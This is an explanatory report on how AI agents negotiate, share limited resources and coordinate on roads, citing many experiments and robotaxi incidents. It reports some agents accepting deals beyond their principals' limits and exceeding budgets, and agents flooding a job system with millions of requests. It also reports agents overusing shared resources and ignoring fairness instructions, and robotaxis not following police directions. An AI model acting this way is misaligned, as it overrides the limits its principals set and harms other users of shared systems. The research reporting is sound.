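A competition led by researchers at MIT gives a reason to doubt that people should tell their agents to be ruthless, despite the accommodating buyer's poor results. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had entrants from over 40 countries write and refine instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then met in a round-robin tournament of more than 180,000 negotiations, ranging from simple sales to contracts that covered several issues at once.

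Warmer agents achieved better outcomes, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. This is compatible with the results of Bergemann and colleagues, because an agent can be warm without conceding quickly. It can thank the other side and ask about their priorities while still holding its price. Warmth may help more when a contract has several issues, since the two sides can then look for trades that benefit both.

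Anthropic found that instructions had little effect in its employee marketplace. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had also set higher asking prices. After allowing for this, aggressive bargaining had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Buyers who asked for it did not pay less either. These results may not conflict with MIT's, because the MIT entrants were refining instructions to win a tournament, while Anthropic's employees described their wishes in an interview of less than ten minutes. Work by Imas, Lee and Misra, which Anthropic cites, also found that people's instructions affected how well their agents did.

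The best AI agents already negotiate about as well as business students, according to *PieArena* (2026), which compared 167 negotiations at an elite business school with more than 25,000 between agents. But *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with AI agents and found that similar results can come from different behaviour.

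### When agents break their principals' limits

A high deal rate is good only if the deals are acceptable. Bergemann and colleagues therefore included 200 products for which the buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum. Any agreement on these products would break at least one side's limit, so the right outcome was no deal.

Most agents kept to their limits, but o3 pushed some weaker sellers past theirs. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own minimum in 11.5 per cent of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5 per cent, even though every agent was instructed to recall its limit and calculate its gain before accepting an offer. Across all buyers, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in only 2.3 per cent of negotiations, so a test against easy opponents would have made it look much safer than it was.

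An agent can also spend too much because it treats a discount as a success. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, but the agent agreed to pay $900.

Stronger models make fewer such mistakes. Against the stubborn seller, a small model with 4 billion parameters exceeded its budget in 15 per cent of negotiations, while GPT-5.4 never did. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) likewise found that in supply-chain bargaining, more capable models were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off. A firm can also use ordinary software to block any payment above a fixed limit, so it need not rely on the model to stay within budget.

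Software cannot enforce wishes that the user never stated. In Anthropic's marketplace, an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured this problem in a book swap. After a five-minute chat about reading tastes, each agent ranked books for its user. For any two books, the agent and the user agreed on the better one 61 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, and less because of how they traded.

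### What happens when agents know each other's limits

Erdogan and colleagues tested whether revealing private information helps AI agents reach deals, and found that the effect depended on the model and the kind of market. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, keeping the rules the same and varying what the agents knew about each other. Copies of the same model usually played all the roles, and each had instructions to maximise its own gain.

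Disclosure did the most harm in auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price, with no chance to talk or revise it. The rules matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A matched pair traded at the midpoint of their prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. In one version, each agent knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In the other, it also knew the exact values and costs.

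| Model | Gains achieved with rankings only | Gains achieved with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The auction still matched the right buyers and sellers. With full disclosure, the pairs formed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 could have achieved more than 99 per cent of the possible gains, but their prices were too far apart. Suppose a seller with a cost of 30 knows that the buyer values the item at 90. The seller might ask for 75, expecting the buyer to accept a small gain. The buyer knows the seller's cost and might bid 45 for the same reason. Any price between 30 and 90 would have suited both, but no trade happens because the bid is below the asking price.

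Unlike the failure in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, this one happens even though neither side is hiding anything. The agents fail because they have not agreed on how to divide a gain that both can see. Private information mainly prevents deals that are worth little, whereas full disclosure mainly stopped trades in the markets with the widest margins, where nine of the ten models completed fewer trades.

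When one buyer and one seller could exchange offers, disclosure often helped them agree but made the split less equal. With four messages, full disclosure raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate to 93 per cent, from 70 per cent when the agents were told only whether a deal was possible. Erdogan and colleagues scored each agreement as four times the buyer's share multiplied by the seller's share, so an equal split scores 1 and a completely one-sided split scores 0. The average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24, roughly equivalent to going from a 70–30 split to a 94–6 split.

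The agent that moved first usually gained. With only two messages, the first agent makes an offer that the other can only accept or reject. In that setting, GPT-5.1 sellers with full information took 97 per cent of the gain when they moved first and less than 1 per cent when they moved second. Longer negotiations gave the second agent a chance to make a counteroffer. With six messages, disclosure improved the overall result, counting both agreement and balance, for seven of the ten models.

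Erdogan and colleagues also had agents swap goods. Here disclosure could help agents find better swaps, but it could also help one agent take more from the other. Suppose agent A has two apples and agent B has two pears. A values an apple at 20 and a pear at 80, while B values an apple at 80 and a pear at 20.

| Swap | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two apples for two pears | 120 | 120 | 240 |
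| One apple for two pears | 140 | 40 | 180 |

If A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain from the second swap and insist on it, which gives A 20 more than the first swap and B 80 less. GPT-6 Sol made more counteroffers of this kind after full disclosure, and its total gains fell from 98 to 91 per cent of the maximum. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 72 to 86 per cent because it found better swaps. With ten kinds of goods, good swaps were harder to find, and full disclosure helped nine of the ten models.

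A mediator could use the information without passing it on. Erdogan and colleagues gave another copy of the model all the values, told it to maximise the total gain, and let each side accept or reject its proposal. The results came close to the maximum. But the experimenters gave the mediator the true values. In a real market it would have to ask the agents, who would again have a reason to exaggerate.

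### Do people with weaker agents lose, and do they notice?

The clearest evidence about people with weaker agents comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the marketplace for its employees. Claude interviewed 69 people about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each person received $100 to spend and an agent with instructions based on the interview. The agents posted listings and haggled on Slack without asking anyone to approve a deal. They completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

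Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which was real. In the real version and one other, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large, since the average price was $20.05. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when an Opus agent was selling it, and for $38 to the same buyer when a Haiku agent was. Anthropic did not control which deals took place, so the price differences may partly reflect Opus agents finding better opportunities.

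The people with Haiku showed little sign of noticing. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus agents had an average rating of 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

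With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. But these participants saw the results of all four markets, while an ordinary customer sees only one deal and can't know what a better agent would have achieved.

Weaker agents also did worse in other experiments, but the size of the disadvantage varied. Stanford HAI reports that in simulated retail negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. In the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 12 per cent of the total gain from the deal when it bought from o3, while o3 kept 62 per cent when it bought from DeepSeek-V3.

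Buying a better agent may be a poor remedy for society as a whole. In Project Deal, Opus gave sellers and buyers almost the same advantage, so the price would hardly change if both sides upgraded. Each person still has a reason to upgrade, since keeping a weaker agent means losing to people who have upgraded. Better agents benefit everyone only if they also find deals that weaker agents would have missed.

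### Is a weak agent better than none?

Unequal agents could still leave everyone better off if they make negotiation easy enough. Half of the items in Project Deal sold for $12 or less. Few people would spend half an hour haggling over such an item, which is why many are never sold. An agent can do the haggling for very little money, and a person who gets $38 for a broken bike is better off than one who never sells it, even if a stronger agent would have got $65. Anthropic suggests that agents could increase the gains from trade in this way, and 46 per cent of participants said they would pay for such a service.

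The experiment does not show how many deals were new, because Anthropic did not run a comparison market in which people traded for themselves. The participants were also volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues. Commercial sellers would have stronger reasons to exploit a customer's agent, for example by tricking it into revealing the most its user would pay. Someone cheated by a neighbour could warn others or go to court, but Anthropic points out that agents have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to.

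The argument that AI agents help people by making negotiation easier is strongest for small deals that people would otherwise never make. It is much weaker for cars, rents or supply contracts, which people and firms already negotiate because so much money is at stake. In these deals, a weak agent mostly moves money from its principal to the other side, and a principal who bargains well may be better off without one.

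## What happens when many agents draw on the same limited resource?

People who share a lake, a booking system or a computer server usually can't stop one another from using it. Each user gets the full benefit of taking more, while everyone shares the harm. In a 1968 essay, the ecologist Garrett Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons, where a commons is a resource that many people can use.

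### How a lake runs out of fish

Suppose five fishers share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. At the end of each month, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) uses these figures in GovSim, a simulation it introduced to test whether language-model agents can share a resource. If each fisher takes 10 tons a month from a full lake, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so the group can take the same catch every month.

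Now suppose one fisher takes 20 tons. Only 40 tons remain, and they grow to 80. To bring the lake back to 100, the group must again leave 50 tons, so it can catch only 30 the next month. If the five share that loss equally, each catches 4 tons less than usual. Over the two months, the fisher who took extra still gains 6 tons, while the group as a whole loses 10. Every fisher has the same incentive to take extra, so this is a social dilemma.

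If everyone takes slightly too much, the lake empties quickly. At 12 tons each instead of 10, it lasts less than three months.

| Month | Fish at start | Total catch | Fish left | After regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The group catches 160 tons in all. At 10 tons each, it would have caught 600 over a year.

### When automation removes a natural limit

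Many shared services need few rules because using them takes effort. Few diners, for example, would phone every restaurant in town to keep their options open. The over-booking assistant that Hammond and colleagues describe would remove that effort, but it is still hypothetical. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) also presents it only as something an agent might do.

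Bank deposits are another hypothetical case. Banks can lend out most of their deposits partly because few customers move their savings whenever another bank offers slightly more interest. If agents moved the money automatically, a small difference in rates could drain a bank's deposits faster than the bank could call in its loans.

Automation is already overloading websites and volunteer projects. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots accounted for about 35 per cent of its page views but 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic, because bots often read obscure pages, which cost more to deliver than popular ones. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws because they were getting too many worthless ones, many written with AI. Neither case required sophisticated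 agents, since most web crawlers follow simple rules and people chose to send the reports to curl.

Anthropic produced a similar overload with language-model agents in 2026. It asked them to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up background programs that sent the system up to 30 requests a second to accept their jobs. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

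A single program making 30 requests a second makes 108,000 an hour, so ten of them would reach 2.4 million in a little over two hours. As with the lake, each agent had a reason to send requests more often, because one that waited would lose its place to the others. Anthropic also blames the agents' similarity, since agents built on the same model tend to choose the same tactic. The figures do not show how many jobs the system would have accepted if the agents had taken turns, so they measure the volume of requests better than the harm it caused.

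### Early language models and the shared lake

In GovSim, five copies of one language model shared a resource for up to 12 months. Each month they chose privately how much to take, saw what everyone had taken, and then talked. The resource collapsed if fewer than 5 units remained. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on three resources with the same underlying mathematics: fish in a lake, grass on a shared pasture, and clean water in a river that factories polluted.

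| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months | Average total per agent (sustainable maximum 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 | 20 |

The best model preserved the resource in only 53.3 per cent of runs. Many smaller models used it up in the first month, which gave each agent about 20 units.

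The failures seem to have come more from poor foresight than from greed. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model on its own to choose a sustainable amount to take, none did so more than 30 per cent of the time. Models that could work out the sustainable limit by predicting what others would take tended to preserve the resource for longer.

The researchers then reminded agents, based on the question "What if everybody does that?", that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Groups with the reminder lasted four months longer on average. The reminder also contained the sustainable limit, which many models had failed to work out, and this weakens the result as evidence of moral reasoning.

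Communication helped too. In the four models that had preserved the resource in more than 10 per cent of runs, removing the discussions increased overuse by 22 per cent. But GovSim's agents could talk only after their first harvest, which was too late for groups that had already emptied the lake.

Cooperation was also vulnerable to newcomers. When a selfish agent joined four established GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

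Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing version and also tested groups that mixed models. Five copies of GPT-4o-mini took 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month, while five copies of DeepSeek-V3 preserved it all year. When one GPT-4o-mini agent fished with four DeepSeek agents, it cut its catch after they talked, and the lake lasted. With two GPT-4o-mini agents in the group, the lake lasted the year in only one run out of three, and with three of them it collapsed in the first month.

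The story around the problem also affected whether models cooperated. When the researchers kept the mathematics but replaced the fish with rubbish that housemates had to clear away, most of the models that had emptied the lake cooperated for the full 12 months, and some discussed a rota for the chore. A model's result in the fishing version is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle other shared resources.

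### What newer models do

Some newer models preserve the lake reliably, but others still empty it within three rounds. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models in a harder version of the fishing scenario. Each of the five agents needed 7 tons of fish per round to survive and could save any surplus. Together they needed 35 tons, well below the 50 a full lake could supply.

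In one version the agents could only fish and talk. In another, they could also write laws, such as a catch limit or a penalty for exceeding it, as short computer programs. Software tested each proposal, the agents voted, and any law that passed applied automatically in later rounds. The table shows results from five runs per model.

| Model | Lake and at least one agent lasted 12 rounds | Lasted with no agent starving | No agent starving, with laws |
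|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All models | 72.5% | 52.5% | 75.0% |

Without laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round. Mistral Large 3 never overfished, but on average more than three of its five agents starved, apparently because they caught too little. These results are not directly comparable with GovSim's, because GovSim's agents could not starve. They also come from small or older models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

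The option to make laws raised the share of runs without starvation from 52.5 to 75 per cent. That gain was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons, and Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws. The large improvement in Claude Haiku 4.5 is promising but is based on five runs.

Laws barely helped when there was too little for everyone. In a third scenario, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 tons per round, enough for four agents. At least one agent starved or the lake collapsed in every run without laws and in 97.5 per cent of runs with them. Agents often proposed expelling members to save the rest, then voted the proposals down.

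Two changes each raised that figure to 27.5 per cent. When the agents could reason at length before deciding, every success involved expelling someone. When the group instead had a reserve of 100 units that it could share out by law, ten of the eleven successes kept all five agents.

### Does cooperation grow over generations?

Developers regularly replace their models, and users switch to agents that do better. Vallinder and Hughes studied how this kind of selection affects cooperation, using a game in which players give to each other rather than draw on a resource that can run out.

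Twelve copies of a model each began with 10 units. In every round, agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair could give the other any part of its units. The recipient got twice the amount given. No two agents met twice, so a donor could benefit from giving only through its reputation. Each donor saw what its partner had last given, what that partner's previous partner had given, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the richest six agents survived. Six new ones read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations. Agents would finish a generation with 10 units each if nobody gave anything, and with an average of 30,720 if everyone always gave everything.

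Cooperation grew substantially in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It declined in all five runs with GPT-4o, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash it sometimes rose and then crashed. The first generation's generosity seemed to matter. In Claude's three successful runs, agents initially gave away 50 to 54 per cent of their holdings, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs a minimum level of early generosity to avoid sliding into mutual defection, but five runs are too few to establish such a threshold.

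Selection may not explain all of the growth in cooperation. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, so cooperation might have grown even if the survivors had been chosen at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this objection and includes a comparison without selection in its own experiment, which uses a different game.

More information about reputation also helped cooperation here. When agents saw only one step of history, cooperation grew less with Claude and not at all with Gemini. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a longer history either made more complex norms possible or let agents learn more about how the rest of the group behaved.

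### Which remedies have worked in tests?

The simplest remedy is to let the agents talk to each other. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum where agents could agree on rules of use might have prevented the flood of job requests, but it did not test this. GovSim supports the idea for agents that want the resource to last. A forum offers less protection against an agent that agrees to a limit and then ignores it.

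Leadership can make discussion more effective. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), candidates proposed plans for managing a GovSim-style resource, and the agents elected one of them as leader. The winner's plan guided the next harvest but was not binding. Elected leadership increased survival time by 128.6 per cent and total welfare by 55.4 per cent. Timing may explain part of the gain, because these agents received a common plan before they harvested, whereas GovSim's agents did not talk until after they had harvested.

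A quota limits what each agent can take, whether or not that agent is cooperative. Catch limits were the most common type of law in Rehm's experiment. In the runs without extra reasoning or a reserve, agents passed 35 per cent of the catch limits they proposed. In a job queue, the system could ignore requests above a fixed rate, so agents would gain nothing by asking 30 times a second. Outside a simulation, a quota also requires a way to tell users apart, since one person could run many agents under different names.

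Punishment helps people cooperate in many experiments, but it has worked poorly with language models. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round to keep or put into their group's pool. The game multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. If all seven were in one group, an agent got back about 0.23 of each token it contributed, so each earned the most by keeping its tokens. Agents could choose a group whose members could spend one token to take three away from another member or to give another member one as a reward.

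| Participants | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of choices that contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The models that made the largest contributions rarely punished anyone. Llama and DeepSeek gave far more rewards than punishments, while people did the opposite. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, often contributed little and avoided the group with sanctions. Longer reasoning therefore reduced cooperation here, although it helped Rehm's agents survive scarcity.

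Two other experiments give reason for caution about letting agents punish each other. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish reduced contributions slightly. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors pay to destroy twice that amount of a partner's wealth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became somewhat more cooperative and used the option in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini 1.5 Flash used it in 14 per cent and ended up much poorer. Penalties that follow fixed rules, like those in Rehm's laws, avoid this kind of excess because no agent decides when to punish.

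Fees could discourage overuse now that automation has removed the effort that once did. If a restaurant charged $10 for each late cancellation, a user whose assistant booked twenty tables and cancelled nineteen of them late would pay $190. Tewolde and colleagues ran the closest test of this idea. Payment contracts were among the most effective arrangements they tried, but their games did not involve a resource that could run out.

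Payments can also make access less equal. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026), agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time and could pay a fee to secure a place in the queue. Some agents repeatedly captured the cheap time, leaving others with slower or unaffordable service, and instructions to behave fairly often didn't stop them. The system could instead charge a fee for each request, which would discourage flooding, and assign places in the queue by lottery or in turn.

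## Can self-driving cars coordinate with each other and with people?

A road is a shared resource too, and a fee can limit how many people use it at once. Drivers also have to agree on who goes first, often within a second or two and without speaking. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, now do this every day on public roads. Serious crashes have been rare, but the cars have blocked junctions, ambulances and one another.

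### What drivers need from one another

Dafoe and colleagues use self-driving cars to illustrate the four capabilities that cooperation requires. A car needs understanding to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it, or whether a driver in the next lane urgently needs to cross. It also needs communication to follow a police officer's wave, or to tell others that it is idling in a narrow car park because a car ahead is about to pull out.

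Commitment matters when a courteous driver could lose out. Suppose car A wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Car B would make room for A to pass through its lane, but not to stay in it. Unless A can credibly promise to keep going, B has a reason to close the gap. Similarly, a driver waiting for a parking space might let other cars pass if they could promise not to take it.

Institutions such as congestion pricing, which charges drivers for using busy roads, can improve traffic as a whole. Suppose 1,000 cars travel into a city each morning by one of two roads. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The time on the short road rises in proportion to traffic, from 30 minutes with 500 cars to 60 minutes with 1,000. If everyone takes the short road, every trip takes 60 minutes and nobody gains by switching.

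If half the cars moved to the wide road, their trips would still last 60 minutes, but the other half would need only 30. This is a Pareto improvement, but it is not stable, because each driver on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching back. A toll on the short road that drivers consider as bad as a 30-minute delay would remove that temptation. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether a navigation app could achieve such improvements while still giving drivers a reason to use it. An app could offer each driver the short road every other day, for an average trip of 45 minutes, but a driver who ignored it and always took the short road would average about 30.

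### Why conventions matter

Two self-driving cars on the same road have nearly the same goal, because a collision would harm both far more than pushing ahead could benefit either. Their main risk is therefore miscoordination, which they can avoid without communicating if both follow the same convention.

Hammond and colleagues tested what happens when self-driving cars follow different traffic rules. In their scenario, an ambulance approaches two cars from behind on a two-lane road. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American rules, which tell drivers to move to the right. They trained another copy on the Indian rules used in the experiment, which told drivers to move to the left. A third model described pictures of simulated road scenes in words, and the two trained models each chose an action, such as moving to the right lane. The researchers counted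 a failure whenever conflicting moves blocked the ambulance.

The two trained models failed in 31 of 40 scenes, while copies of GPT-3.5 without the extra training failed in only 2. The untrained copies probably did better because they had the same habits.

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was simple and left out complex sensors and continuous steering. They also chose two rules that contradict each other, which made a high failure rate likely. A real company would train its cars on the rules of the country they drive in. The experiment shows how two sensible rules can clash, but not how often this would happen on a real road.

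Conventions that are local or rarely written down are a more realistic problem. In a "traffic break", California police cars zigzag slowly across a freeway to hold back the vehicles behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the motoring journalist Hogan recalls that his first one confused him, but he slowed down anyway because a police officer swerving with lights on probably did not want him to try to pass.

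On 6 November 2026, a car belonging to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, came upon a police traffic break near San Francisco. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how the car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars until officers closed the gap. Hogan argues that driving is social behaviour as well as rule-following, because people wave each other through and read each other's faces.

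### Stand-offs and blocked junctions

Robotaxis can have trouble coordinating even with cars from their own fleet. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that three Waymos blocked a dead-end street on 6 December 2025. Two had touched at low speed while turning around, and the third, coming the other way, could not get past. Waymo said it would learn from the incident, according to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*.

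In Austin, Texas, a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and left a Tesla robotaxi stuck between it and another Waymo (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*). These incidents did little harm, but human drivers usually end such deadlocks within seconds, when one of them backs up or waves the other through.

A much larger failure followed on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymos stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them.

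Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. The confirmation requests had worked in smaller outages, but this time so many cars sent them at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

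Long waits build up even if cars send requests only slightly faster than staff can answer them. Suppose staff can answer 10 requests a minute and the cars send 12. After half an hour, 60 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait six minutes. Each request is sensible on its own, but the waiting cars slow traffic for everyone, including other Waymos.

Waymo paused its service and sent the cars back to depots in waves. It then began giving them more information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and revised its rules for requesting confirmation. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous technology at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should also demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

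On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Reuters (2026) reported that police blamed a "system failure" whose cause was still under investigation the next day. China then suspended new permits for such vehicles and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The Wuhan cars depended on the same system, so a single fault could stop many of them at once without any car misjudging another.

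Traffic jams can also disable electric robotaxis. During San Francisco's 4 July celebrations in 2026, Waymos idling in heavy traffic ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

### Police officers and ambulances

The most serious incidents have involved emergency crews, who often need drivers to ignore the normal rules. The Austin Chronicle reports that early on 1 March 2026, a Waymo stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in central Austin. The ambulance had to take another route, but city officials said this did not affect patient care.

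Minutes later, four or five Waymos held up more ambulances at a junction that firefighters had set aside for them. Police and firefighters tried to wave the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic lights. The cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote staff. An Austin police lieutenant said that self-driving cars were following traffic signals more than officers' directions, which the department had noticed since July 2023.

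In July 2026 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. It said emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and called meetings to hear the companies' solutions. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites a TechCrunch investigation which found that, by March, first responders had physically taken control of Waymos in at least six emergencies.

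California went further and banned Waymo from its freeways from 11 November 2026. The state cited the traffic break and an incident in which three Waymos entered a construction zone (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

Waymo also issued two recalls, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy in late November. The other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's signal, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo finished updating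 its cars' software to address this on 6 November, the day of the traffic break.

### Do people take advantage of cautious cars?

In the earlier example of two drivers heading straight at each other, a driver who visibly cannot turn the wheel wins. A self-driving car is in the opposite position because everyone knows it will do almost anything to avoid a collision. Adam Millard-Ball argued in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) that pedestrians will therefore step out in front of such cars with little fear.

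People have less reason to give way to safer cars. Suppose stepping into the road saves a pedestrian a short wait, and being hit would be 100,000 times as bad as that wait. If one human driver in 1,000 would fail to stop, the expected harm from stepping out is 100 times as bad as waiting, so the pedestrian stays on the pavement. If only one self-driving car in a million would fail to stop, the expected harm is a tenth as bad as waiting, so the pedestrian steps out.

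Experiments suggest that people also feel less obliged to be fair to machines. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which people played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma with either a person or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI to cooperate about as much as a person would, but they cooperated less with it. They were taking advantage of the AI's expected kindness, not protecting themselves from a partner they distrusted.

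This tendency may depend on culture. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) found that Americans exploited cooperative AI agents more than cooperative people, while participants in Japan treated the two much the same. Both papers studied games, but in traffic, a person who exploits a robotaxi often also delays its passenger or the drivers waiting behind it.

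One response is to make the cars more assertive. Waymo has done this, partly because overly passive cars disrupt traffic, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). However, assertiveness is a limited deterrent, because pedestrians who know the car will eventually stop can ignore its assertive driving. Fines for deliberately obstructing traffic could deter them without the car having to threaten anyone, and its cameras could supply the evidence.

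### Crash records and the case for communicating cars

Despite these failures, robotaxis seem to crash much less than human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless trips with human driving in the same cities. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. The junction figure is especially relevant to coordination because drivers there constantly have to settle who goes first.

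Local counts are less informative. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the county around Austin had 15,872 crashes in 2024, while the city recorded two involving a self-driving car. That comparison does not account for how few self-driving cars there were. Crash statistics also miss some harms, such as a self-driving car blocking an ambulance without hitting anything. Austin logged 248 self-driving car incidents of all kinds between 2023 and spring 2026, although nobody had independently verified the reports.

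Cars that exchanged messages could in principle coordinate better than people do. At 108 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react to the brake lights ahead travels 45 metres before braking. A car that received a radio warning and reacted within a tenth of a second would travel 3 metres, so such cars could safely drive much closer together. Dafoe and colleagues add that a car could warn those behind it about debris on the road.

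Messages from self-driving cars could replace traffic lights. In *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008), Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone simulated a junction where each approaching car books the space and time it needs to cross, and found far shorter delays than with traffic lights. The system works best when nearly every vehicle can make a booking, but pedestrians, cyclists and drivers of ordinary cars cannot.

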